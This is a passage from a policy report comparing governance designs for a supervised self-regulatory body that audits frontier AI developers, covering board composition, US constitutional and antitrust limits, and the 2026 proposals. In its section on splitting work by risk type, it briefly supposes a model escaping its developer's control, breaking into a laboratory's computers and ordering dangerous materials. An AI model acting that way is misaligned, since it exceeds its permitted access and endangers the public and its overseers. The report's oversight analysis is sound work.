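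Dual approval would also let the industry keep out its critics. If one of the 12 independent seats is empty on a board with ten industry governors, a candidate needs votes from six industry governors and six of the 11 remaining independents. Five industry governors could therefore block a candidate whom all the independents support. If they kept two seats empty, the independents' 12–10 majority would become a 10–10 tie. Letting the nominating committee fill a seat temporarily after 60 days would remove the incentive to stall.

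Thomas would let only the board remove its members. This protects governors from the president, but if the industry had a majority on the board, no outsider could remove the governors who gave it that majority. Under FINRA's rules, a governor must leave if most of the other governors decide that the governor no longer fits the seat's category. When the vote concerns one of the 11 public governors, 10 public and 10 industry governors remain, so the chief executive could cast the deciding vote. An AI body's supervisor could have a narrow power to remove a governor for misconduct, such as hiding a payment received from a developer, and the governor could appeal in court.

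FINRA's governors serve three-year terms and can usually serve a second. A public governor who wants a second term has a reason to please the board, just as Pell had a reason to please Larkfield. Thomas prefers staggered terms of more than four years. A single six-year term would remove that reason, though a bad appointment would also last six years. If the terms were staggered, a board with 12 public governors would replace two of them each year.

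In September 2026, a working group of the companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI was discussing possible leaders, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. The candidates included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes. The group had not yet approached everyone it was considering. None of the people named in the article is known mainly for representing consumers or workers. The Authority plans to accredit auditors, so Barnes might advise on standards that METR would have to meet.

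### Advisory seats, majorities and chambers

A board can take advice from outsiders without giving them a vote. FINRA, for example, has appointed investor advocates to a committee that advises on its system for settling disputes between customers and brokers, but the board can reject the committee's recommendations. The table compares this with arrangements that give outsiders more power.

| Arrangement | Can outsiders pass a rule? | Can they block one? | Main weakness |
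|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | No | No | The board can ignore it |
| Minority of seats | Only with industry votes | Only if the industry is divided | Outsiders appear to consent to rules they opposed |
| Public majority | Yes, if they stay united | Yes, if they stay united | A few members can give the industry control |
| Separate chambers | Only with the industry's agreement | Yes | Deadlock |
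| Control by civil society | Yes | Yes | Companies may refuse to join |

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for certifying wood from well-managed forests, is the best-known example of separate chambers. Its members belong to an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes regardless of its size, and within each chamber the votes are split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. A motion needs a majority in every chamber to pass.

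If an AI body gave eight seats each to developers, public-interest groups and academics, a motion would need 13 of the 24 votes under simple majority rule. The developers could pass one with the support of five academics, even if every public-interest group opposed it. If each group voted in its own chamber, a motion would need five votes in each, so four public-interest members could block it.

Four developers could also block a motion, and deadlock usually suits them better. If the chambers can't agree on a rule for models that companies use only internally, Larkfield can keep using its internal models without a rule. The chamber system would therefore need a deadline like the one Thomas suggests, with the supervisor ready to step in. The deadline would also partly answer the objection that outside members cause delay. In an emergency, staff could act at once and the board could review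 the decision afterwards.

The FSC's record is mixed. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) credits it with improvements in forests and working conditions, but the review it cites is by WWF, which helped found the FSC. The FSC has certified only about 5% of the world's forests. Greenpeace International, another founding member, left in 2018 because it thought the FSC didn't protect forests consistently. Forest companies also choose and pay their own certifiers, so a balanced vote on the standards doesn't guarantee a strict audit.

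The Forum wants civil society to run its proposed AI certification scheme, with half the representation going to poorer countries. Companies and governments would have only a "symbolic" role. This arrangement would reduce the risk of capture, but the Forum recognises that companies with so little say in a voluntary scheme might create a rival label, as American forest companies did in the 1990s. A law requiring developers to join the scheme would prevent that.

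### Does a seat bring influence?

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that began at Harvard Law School, reviewed 40 international initiatives in which companies and civil-society groups jointly set human rights standards. Its report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), found that they could help the two sides learn from each other. But it found little evidence that the initiatives protected the people whose rights were at risk, and only 13% had representatives of those people on their governing bodies. The review had no comparison group. Most of the initiatives were voluntary, so the findings apply more to bodies like the planned Standards Authority than to a supervised SRO.

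The committee writing European standards for the AI Act shows how companies can dominate a body that is formally open to others. A company that follows the finished standards will generally be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. These figures don't measure influence over the text, and national standards bodies cast the formal votes. But companies can pay people to attend years of drafting meetings, which most charities can't afford. The EU does fund a few organisations, including a consumer group and a trade union confederation, to take part without a vote. *Regulating AI without the people* similarly complains that industry associations had much more influence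 than non-profits on the Act itself.

Several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a multi-stakeholder body, in 2016 and promised outsiders equal representation on its board. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020, saying that civil society's role was shrinking and that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. This was one group's judgement, but it shows that equal seats may achieve little if the body has no power over its members.

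Token participation can do harm if the public takes a group's presence as approval. A group should therefore be able to add items to the agenda, demand a recorded vote, and publicly explain its reasons if it resigns. Without these rights, it might do more good by criticising the body from outside.

### Academics

Academics can explain what a test measures and notice when a company has chosen one that makes its model look good. Many have secure jobs, and they are used to criticising each other's methods. But a professor of computer science doesn't represent the people a model might harm, so academic seats can't replace seats for civil society.

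Many academics also depend on the industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. Academics may also have students who want industry jobs. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

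These figures show dependence, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions. Medicine has better evidence that funding affects conclusions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined many studies and found that research funded by drug and device companies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other research. Part of the difference may arise because companies choose to fund research on products that work, and AI research may be different, but there is little reason to think that funding has no effect on computer scientists' conclusions.

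Barring everyone who has ever taken industry money would exclude a large share of the experts. The body could instead require that academic governors have received no money, free computing or shares from a member company for several years before their appointment, and that they accept none during their term. Other academics could still advise on technical questions if they disclosed their funding.

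Thomas doubts the board needs eminent academics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, but Thomas would prefer people with political judgement and experience of challenging managers. The staff would write the rules and run the tests, while the board would approve the rules and settle disputes. On this view, a trade unionist who can tell when an expert is dodging a question may be more useful than another expert. This largely answers the objection that outsiders don't know enough, as long as they have their own experts to ask.

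### Staff, files and dissents

Suppose Larkfield sends the board a 1,200-page safety report a week before a vote. An outside governor who reads 20 pages an hour would need 60 hours to finish it and probably has another job, while a governor from the industry can ask colleagues to summarise it.

Ayres and Braithwaite warn that giving weaker parties legal rights isn't enough, and want the state to pay for technical advisers. On an AI board, outside governors could share a small office whose staff work only for them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so six would cost about $6 million. That would be 0.006% of frontier developers' revenue if they together earned $100 billion, as in the earlier example of an audit levy. Outside governors also need a salary, since otherwise only wealthy people or those with a generous employer could serve. The law should fix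 this budget for several years so that the board can't cut it when outside governors ask awkward questions.

Civil-society groups outside the board need money too. Data Privacy Brasil's *Global AI governance* lists limited funding and opaque selection among the barriers that keep them from taking part effectively. AlgorithmWatch's *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks* calls for non-profit auditors of online platforms to have funding independent of those platforms. Nguyen and colleagues go further and want the writing of safety standards to be funded only by non-industry money.

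Outside governors should see the same confidential files as the industry's governors, under the same penalties for leaks. Some files may require a security clearance, which complicates Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to reserve seats for allied governments as well as public-interest groups. They argue that the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan will be reluctant to accept the findings of an American body that the industry pays for. But Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get the clearances needed for the most sensitive cyber and biological tests. A British governor might therefore vote on the general rules but stay out of decisions that depend on classified results.

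Voting rules should account for absences. By-laws for FINRA's regulatory subsidiary require at least half the public directors to be present for a valid meeting. If a board of 12 public and 10 industry governors used the same rule, only six public governors might attend a meeting with all ten industry governors, who could outvote them 10 to 6. A self-regulatory body for AI auditing could let absent governors vote remotely, or require a majority of all public governors, present or not, to approve major decisions.

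FINRA's board meets in private and then posts a short video about what it discussed. InvestmentNews' *Finra's Board of Governors lacks transparency, critics say* (2018) quotes David Burton of the Heritage Foundation, who wanted meetings to be open unless the board voted to close them. An AI auditing board would need private sessions more often, because it would discuss ways to defeat safeguards, but it could still publish its votes and any dissents soon afterwards. For example, if the board accepted 400 test attacks where its staff had recommended 4,000, an outvoted public governor could explain publicly what the smaller test might miss, so the supervisor would know what to ask about.

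## Legal limits on private regulators in the United States

Outside governors can make a private regulator less dependent on its industry, but American law limits how independent it can be of the government. If Congress required Larkfield to join an AI self-regulatory body and obey its rules, public officials would need the final say over those rules and probably over the most serious penalties.

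### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving its powers to a private body without supervising it. Congress may use private bodies to help regulate an industry as long as public officials keep the final say. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two cases about coal.

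In the 1930s Congress let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with the miners and made the results binding on smaller producers. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) because it let businesses regulate their own competitors. Under a later version of the law, boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

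The agency's final say can be a formality. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers complained that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rubber-stamped the work of a private company that helps run a telecoms subsidy fund. The Court answered that the company's recommendations had no effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Under this doctrine, an AI supervisor could approve a new rule in an afternoon, though other laws might require it to seek public comment first. But a supervisor that approves everything gives an SRO no reason to write strict rules, so the legal minimum is well below what good supervision requires.

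### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority, but at first could check only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the law and with existing rules. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views.

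In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this gave a private body too much power. Congress then let the FTC cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. In its latest opinion, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), the Fifth Circuit accepts that this change solved the problem with the rules. Thomas notes that some courts think a supervisor must be able to edit a private body's rules. If they are right, FERC's limited power over the electricity industry's standards would be a poor model for AI legally as well as practically.

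The same opinion struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and seek court orders without asking the FTC. The FTC can reverse a penalty later, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the court thought this review came too late, partly because the accused might settle before reaching it. Larkfield would face similar pressure if an SRO suspended its model and the appeal took six months.

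In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, upheld the same powers in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. The court reasoned that the FTC has the final say over enforcement as well as rules. For instance, the FTC could require the Authority to get permission before bringing a case. Because the challengers attacked the whole law, they also had the difficult task of showing that no use of it could be valid.

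Petitions to the Supreme Court from parties in both cases were pending on 8 September 2026. The federal government is defending the Authority. Unless the Supreme Court resolves the disagreement, courts could uphold an AI law in one part of the country and strike down the same law in another. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters in Texas and could probably bring a challenge there.

### Alpine Securities against FINRA

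FINRA has so far survived a similar challenge, but it lost some of its power to expel members quickly. In 2019 it accused Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker, of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A FINRA panel found against Alpine in 2022 and ordered it to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued. In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track case to expel Alpine, alleging that the firm had violated the order more than 35,000 times.

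In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The National Law Review quotes the court's reasoning that Alpine would probably win on this point because securities law generally bans a firm from all trading once it loses its membership. The court let the fast-track case continue and left Alpine's other constitutional claims open. One judge wanted to go further, and Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* quotes his objection that the SEC "does not control FINRA's investigations, its prosecutions, or its initial adjudications". The Fifth Circuit made a similar complaint about the regulation of horse racing.

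FINRA changed its rules so that a fast-track expulsion takes effect only after SEC review. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. In April 2026 a district judge ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims and found that she lacked jurisdiction over the eighth, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She held that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC. Alpine had not appealed by the day after the ruling.

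An AI body could easily accept the same limit on expulsion, since it would rarely want to expel a major developer. Applying the limit to suspensions of dangerous models would be a bigger problem, because customers could keep using a model while the supervisor reviewed the case. The supervisor would need its own power to order an emergency suspension.

### When a private board counts as part of the government

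The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone or a department head appoint lesser ones. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made the same argument in court. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, likewise argues that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. The judge in Alpine's case rejected this argument as applied to FINRA, and the Fifth Circuit rejected it as applied to the horse-racing authority.

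The way an AI body's board is chosen could affect whether courts treat the body as part of the government. In a 1995 case about Amtrak, the railway company, the Supreme Court held that a corporation is part of the government, at least for some purposes, if Congress created it to serve public goals and the government keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. If the supervisor had that power over an AI body's governors, a court might treat the body as a government agency. Letting a statute name only the first public governors, as Thomas suggests, would carry less risk. But the line isn't clear, since the Court treated the company in *Consumers' Research* as private even though the FCC appoints its board.

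Government status would also make the board easier for politicians to control. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB as part of the government and ruled that the SEC could dismiss its members at will.

### A supervisor the president can dismiss

Until 2026, Congress could try to protect an AI supervisor from political pressure by making it an independent agency, whose leaders the president could dismiss only for a good reason. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not give this protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) explains that the decision overruled a 1935 precedent. The case was about commissioners of the FTC, which supervises the horse-racing authority, so the FTC now answers more directly to the president.

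The Supreme Court upheld the Federal Reserve's independence the same day it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts gave the Federal Reserve and the federal courts as examples of offices that don't necessarily carry executive power. An agency that approved rules and penalties for AI companies would probably not be such an office.

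Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to choose one agency over another, so the choice should be based on expertise. The SEC knows how to supervise SROs but can't evaluate a model for biological or cyber threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, has more of the skills needed, though the department traditionally promotes business. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI and rely on the SRO's private board for independence, because the president couldn't dismiss the board's members.

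That protection is incomplete because the board's rules would still need the supervisor's approval, and a president who disliked a rule could dismiss the official who approved it. Thomas would limit the subjects on which the supervisor can edit rules, require it to give reasons, and let courts review disputes. These measures would do more to stop an official from rewriting a rule than from quietly discouraging the board from proposing it, so the board should be free to publish its proposals and test results without permission.

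### Antitrust law

A voluntary body largely avoids these constitutional problems because it has no government power to misuse, but it is more exposed to antitrust law. Under the Sherman Act, people harmed by an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade can sue for three times their losses.

Larkfield can decide on its own to delay a model for 60 days or never to hire Pell. If Larkfield and its three main rivals agree to do the same, customers might sue them for restricting supply, and Pell might sue them for organising a boycott. The companies could win if the agreement helped competition more than it harmed it, but they would first have to defend it in court.

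Private regulators might not be able to defend joint safety rules under antitrust law by arguing that competition makes AI companies cut corners, although this is a common argument for such rules. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers similarly defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem.

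Writing standards together can also create legal risk if some companies manipulate the process. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel conduit makers were open to an antitrust claim because the association was private. An AI standards body dominated by a few developers could face a similar claim from a rival or auditor excluded by its standards.

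Developers can reduce the antitrust risk by publishing tests that anyone may use, accepting every auditor that meets objective criteria, and deciding separately when to release their models. But if they decide separately, one company can still release early. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety.

### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

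The Defense Production Act might offer some antitrust protection before Congress acts. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and companies can use the law to defend themselves against antitrust claims over actions those agreements cover. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to help companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

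Thomas suggests using it to let AI developers form an early version of an SRO. They could develop testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government could then buy AI only from companies that followed them. An agreement might reasonably cover shared tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons, warnings about new ways around safeguards, and a minimum testing period for models that pose those dangers. Common rules on biased hiring software would be harder to justify as national defence, and the agreement should exclude prices and unrelated product plans.

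Signing the agreement would be voluntary. A developer with few government contracts could refuse and release its models sooner than developers that signed, so the agreement could make cooperation safer without making it universal. The agreement would also need a president willing to sponsor it.

### Does supervision defeat the purpose?

The Cato Institute thinks the government supervision needed to make a private regulator constitutional could weaken the case for having one. Close supervision subjects the body to the approvals, appeals and delays it was meant to avoid, while loose supervision lets it exercise public power without public accountability.

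Securities regulation gradually moved towards closer supervision. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left the exchanges largely to govern themselves, and the Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded elsewhere. The 1975 reforms subjected more of the exchanges' rules and penalties to federal approval or review. The SEC also pressured the exchanges informally. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Congress didn't generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. The private bodies survived, but federal officials increasingly decided what they could do, a process known as the federalisation of self-regulation.

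This history doesn't show that closer supervision was a mistake, since the Nasdaq scandal happened even after the SEC had gained its stronger powers. Under *Consumers' Research*, the Constitution doesn't require every approval to be slow. Supervision threatens a private body's independence more than its speed, because an official who can quickly approve the body's rules can also refuse them.

Cato proposes varying the degree of control with the function and dividing the work among several specialised bodies. A private laboratory that tests a model at the developer's request isn't exercising government power, but a body that can take the model off the market is. The table shows how this reasoning and the court decisions apply to AI.

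| Function | Could a private body do it? | Government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Research, voluntary standards and tests the developer has agreed to | Yes | Enforcing ordinary law, including antitrust law |
| Accrediting auditors | Yes, if companies may also use other auditors | Reviewing refusals if the law requires an accredited auditor |
| Writing binding rules | It can draft them | Approving each rule, with the power to change it |
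| Demanding records and bringing cases | Courts disagree | Giving permission first would be safest |
| Imposing fines | Courts disagree if the fine applies before review | Reviewing fines before they take effect would be safest |
| Expelling a developer or blocking a model | It can recommend this | Making the decision, or reviewing it before it takes effect |

The first two rows cover most of the work that needs scarce technical staff, so a private body could do it with little supervision. The decisions that need close control should be much rarer. Cato wants Congress to set deadlines for reviewing them, name the court that hears appeals, and say whether a company may keep offering a model under temporary safeguards in the meantime.

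Suppose private testers find on a Monday that Larkfield's new model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The SRO could recommend suspension that evening, and the supervisor might have until Friday to decide. Until then, Larkfield could keep selling the model for programming but would have to block its answers on biology.

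## The 2026 proposals for a frontier AI self-regulatory body

By the summer of 2026, the US government was holding back AI models without a settled procedure. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of models that an export-control order had frozen overnight, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government had overreacted, and a regulator with predictable rules began to look attractive. Most of the proposals that followed borrow from FINRA, but they differ on who should audit developers, who should pay, and whether anyone could stop a release.

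### Thomas's supervised SRO

In April, Thomas proposed that Congress create an agency to supervise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already coordinates safety work among developers. Every major developer except xAI belonged to the Forum. Each company would get a board seat, and the companies' fees would pay for the work.

Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results before release. If it releases the model without doing so, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the SRO does nothing, the agency can sue.

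The July version would instead have member companies elect the industry governors, making it harder for one company to push through a rule that helps only itself. A charge on suppliers of computing power would replace the developers' fees, and the supervisor would develop from the Commerce Department's CAISI. Thomas also proposes that the SRO's staff audit developers, from their choice of training data to their monitoring of released models. Since no developer would hire its own auditor, opinion shopping would largely disappear. Models that a company uses only internally would have to pass the same safety tests.

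Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. Officers who sign off on tests might need a licence from the SRO. A safety officer at Larkfield could lose that licence for signing a false statement, but would have less to fear from refusing to sign one because the officer could take the licence to another employer.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer may have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would make the American companies that offer such models responsible for them. The supervisor would keep a register of tested models, and a company that used one would have to declare that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards.

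CAISI may be an unstable basis for a supervisor. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic.

### Google's FARO

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO), which would be a private, industry-funded body. A federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would oversee it. The board would include both independent and industry directors, but the paper doesn't specify which group would have the majority.

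FARO would eventually set technical standards for models. Until then, developers would hire independent auditors once a year to check whether the developers had followed their own safety frameworks. Google calls these "procedural" audits. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described them as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

The auditor would see a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, in which a developer summarizes how its models work and how they did in tests. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the report became final. The final report would go to FARO in confidence.

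There are reasonable arguments for each of these rules, since they protect trade secrets and let the company correct mistakes. But Larkfield writes its own model cards. If Pell saw little else, it couldn't find out about a test that Larkfield had left out.

Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would attest to FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. Google specifies no penalty for a false statement and no date for moving from procedural audits to "substantive" ones, which would evaluate the models themselves.

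### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan in July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a body whose own staff would test models, alongside federal agencies and national laboratories. They would consult developers about the tests at first, but later write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

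Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". The essay's wording sets a maximum, so Larkfield could submit its model two days before launch and still comply. Kahn instead reports the period as at least 30 days. Even 30 days is short compared with the four months Apollo Research has for its work at OpenAI.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide when the tests had met this standard. If the developers had a say, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

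Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. This would be an unusual role for a private organisation, and it would be very risky for the companies unless they had an antitrust exemption.

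### The Treasury plan

Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, news broke that the government was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Under the plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but President Trump had not yet done so.

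The plan would give Wall Street firms, which worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, a larger role in setting safety standards alongside the AI companies. Banks would be useful critics of weak standards on hacking because they would be among the victims of attacks, but they would have less reason to object to weak standards on biological weapons.

Nobody outside the government knew what tests the regulator would require, how it would be funded, or what the SEC would do. A draft executive order for a federally supervised body later failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan.

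### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun their own talks about a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By 24 September the three companies had decided to go ahead without government oversight.

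OpenAI had argued for something stronger in June, when its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* said that the world needed more than voluntary commitments and company policies. The new plan may be a stopgap until Congress acts, but a working private body could give Congress an excuse to wait.

The Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by 6 December, and its board, funding and enforcement powers are still not public.

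The companies in the White House accord have until 31 December to hire their first auditors, and will probably do so before the Authority can certify anyone. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are in the accord but are not founders of the Authority. If the Authority refused to certify Meta's auditor, Meta could still keep that auditor.

Certification could matter much more to the auditors. Suppose Pell earns $2 million a year from each of the three founders, and a harsh report on one of them gives it a 50% chance of losing its certificate and all three clients. In the incentive model from earlier, the loss needed to keep Pell honest rises from $200 million to $600 million. Without an independent panel to certify auditors, the companies under audit would jointly control who may audit them. A panel that applied published criteria and allowed appeals would reduce the pressure on auditors to soften their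 reports.

### Splitting up the work

Two of the alternatives would avoid putting so much power in one organisation. Nguyen and colleagues would have different organisations write standards, build testing tools, and evaluate models. Only non-industry money would fund the standards. Developers would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results could be compared. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, might partner with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

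Developers would commit to providing both funding and model access for several years, including access to internal models. This addresses a weakness of the funds described earlier, under which an evaluator can have a secure grant but no model to examine. Under a five-year agreement, for example, Larkfield couldn't keep paying for evaluation while quietly denying evaluators access to its newest model.

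Nguyen and colleagues also propose three levels of disclosure for the body's findings: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. A body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its results would themselves be secret. They would fix the levels before the first evaluation, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. They do not specify what would happen to a developer whose model does badly.

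The Cato Institute would instead divide the work by type of risk. A private body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing. The bodies could audit each other, and published performance data would show which were too lenient. Cato admits that developers might try to have their models reviewed by whichever body seemed easiest.

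This works best for dangers that an existing agency already handles. No existing agency is an obvious fit for the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. Two bodies can also both miss a flaw. For example, if a model can break into a laboratory's computers and order dangerous materials, the cyber team and the biology team might each expect the other to test for it.

### Competing private regulators

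Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, developed the idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government would license several private regulators and require every developer to use one. The government would set the results it wants, and the regulators would compete to find good ways of achieving them. In theory, a regulator could win customers by inventing a faster and more reliable test, but the government would revoke its licence if it let dangerous models through.

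Thomas objects that the government would end up repeating the private regulator's work. If the government required that no more than one attack in 1,000 get past a model's safeguards, officials would have to run thousands of attacks themselves to find out whether the regulator had measured this correctly. Checking that the regulator followed a prescribed procedure would take much less work, but the procedure itself could be bad.

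Competition is a bigger worry because a private regulator that depends on developers for its income would have the same reasons to be lenient as rating agencies and New York's garages, unless the government could detect leniency quickly and was willing to revoke licences.

A related proposal, which Thomas calls "private governance", is meant to make developers care about each other's behaviour. Developers that joined a certified private body would be protected from some lawsuits, but all of them could lose that protection if one member's lapse led the body to lose its certificate. Careful companies would therefore avoid lax bodies. However, a developer could join a tiny body with one or two similar companies that wouldn't put much pressure on it.

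### Direct government power

Anthropic is helping to plan a body without government oversight, but its chief executive, Amodei, wants a regulator more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. It would be a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

By early December, members of Congress had drafted three bills along these lines. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

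The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of it would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

A government agency would not depend on the industry for money or board members, but it could still depend on it for expertise. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. The agency had the legal power to ground the design before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

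### The designs side by side

A dash means that the designers have not published an answer. The table omits the Treasury plan because only its supervisor could be filled in, direct government regulation because it has no members or board to compare, and regulatory markets because they come in too many versions to fit in one column.

| | Thomas (July) | Google | Hassabis | Standards Authority | Nguyen and colleagues | Cato Institute |
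|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory above 10²⁶ training operations | Developers of frontier models | Voluntary at first | Three founders | — | Models above CAISI's thresholds |
| Funding | Charge on computing suppliers | Industry | Mostly industry | — | No industry money for standards | — |
| Supervisor | Commerce agency built around CAISI | Any of several federal agencies | Federal government | None | — | One existing agency per type of risk |
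| Board | Independent majority | Mixed, majority unclear | Independent majority | — | Seats for allies and public-interest groups | — |
| Who audits | SRO's own staff | Auditors the developer hires | The body, with agencies and outside auditors | Outside auditors | Public-interest institutions | Private specialised bodies |
| Who certifies auditors | Not needed | — | — | The Authority | — | Agencies set minimum requirements |
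| Guaranteed access | Yes, including internal models | A fixed set of documents | Not at first | — | Yes, including internal models | An agency can compel it |
| Publication of findings | — | None, as reports go only to FARO | — | — | Unclassified ratings | Evaluators' performance |
| Sanctions | Extra tests, closer monitoring, fines, suspension | — | Eventually, no US release without a pass | — | — | A federal agency decides or reviews them |

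The designers have given more thought to board membership than to public disclosure. Only Nguyen and colleagues clearly provide for people outside the system to learn how a model performed. Without such disclosure, customers and insurers would have to trust the body's word, as they now have to trust the company's.

### Paying for the body

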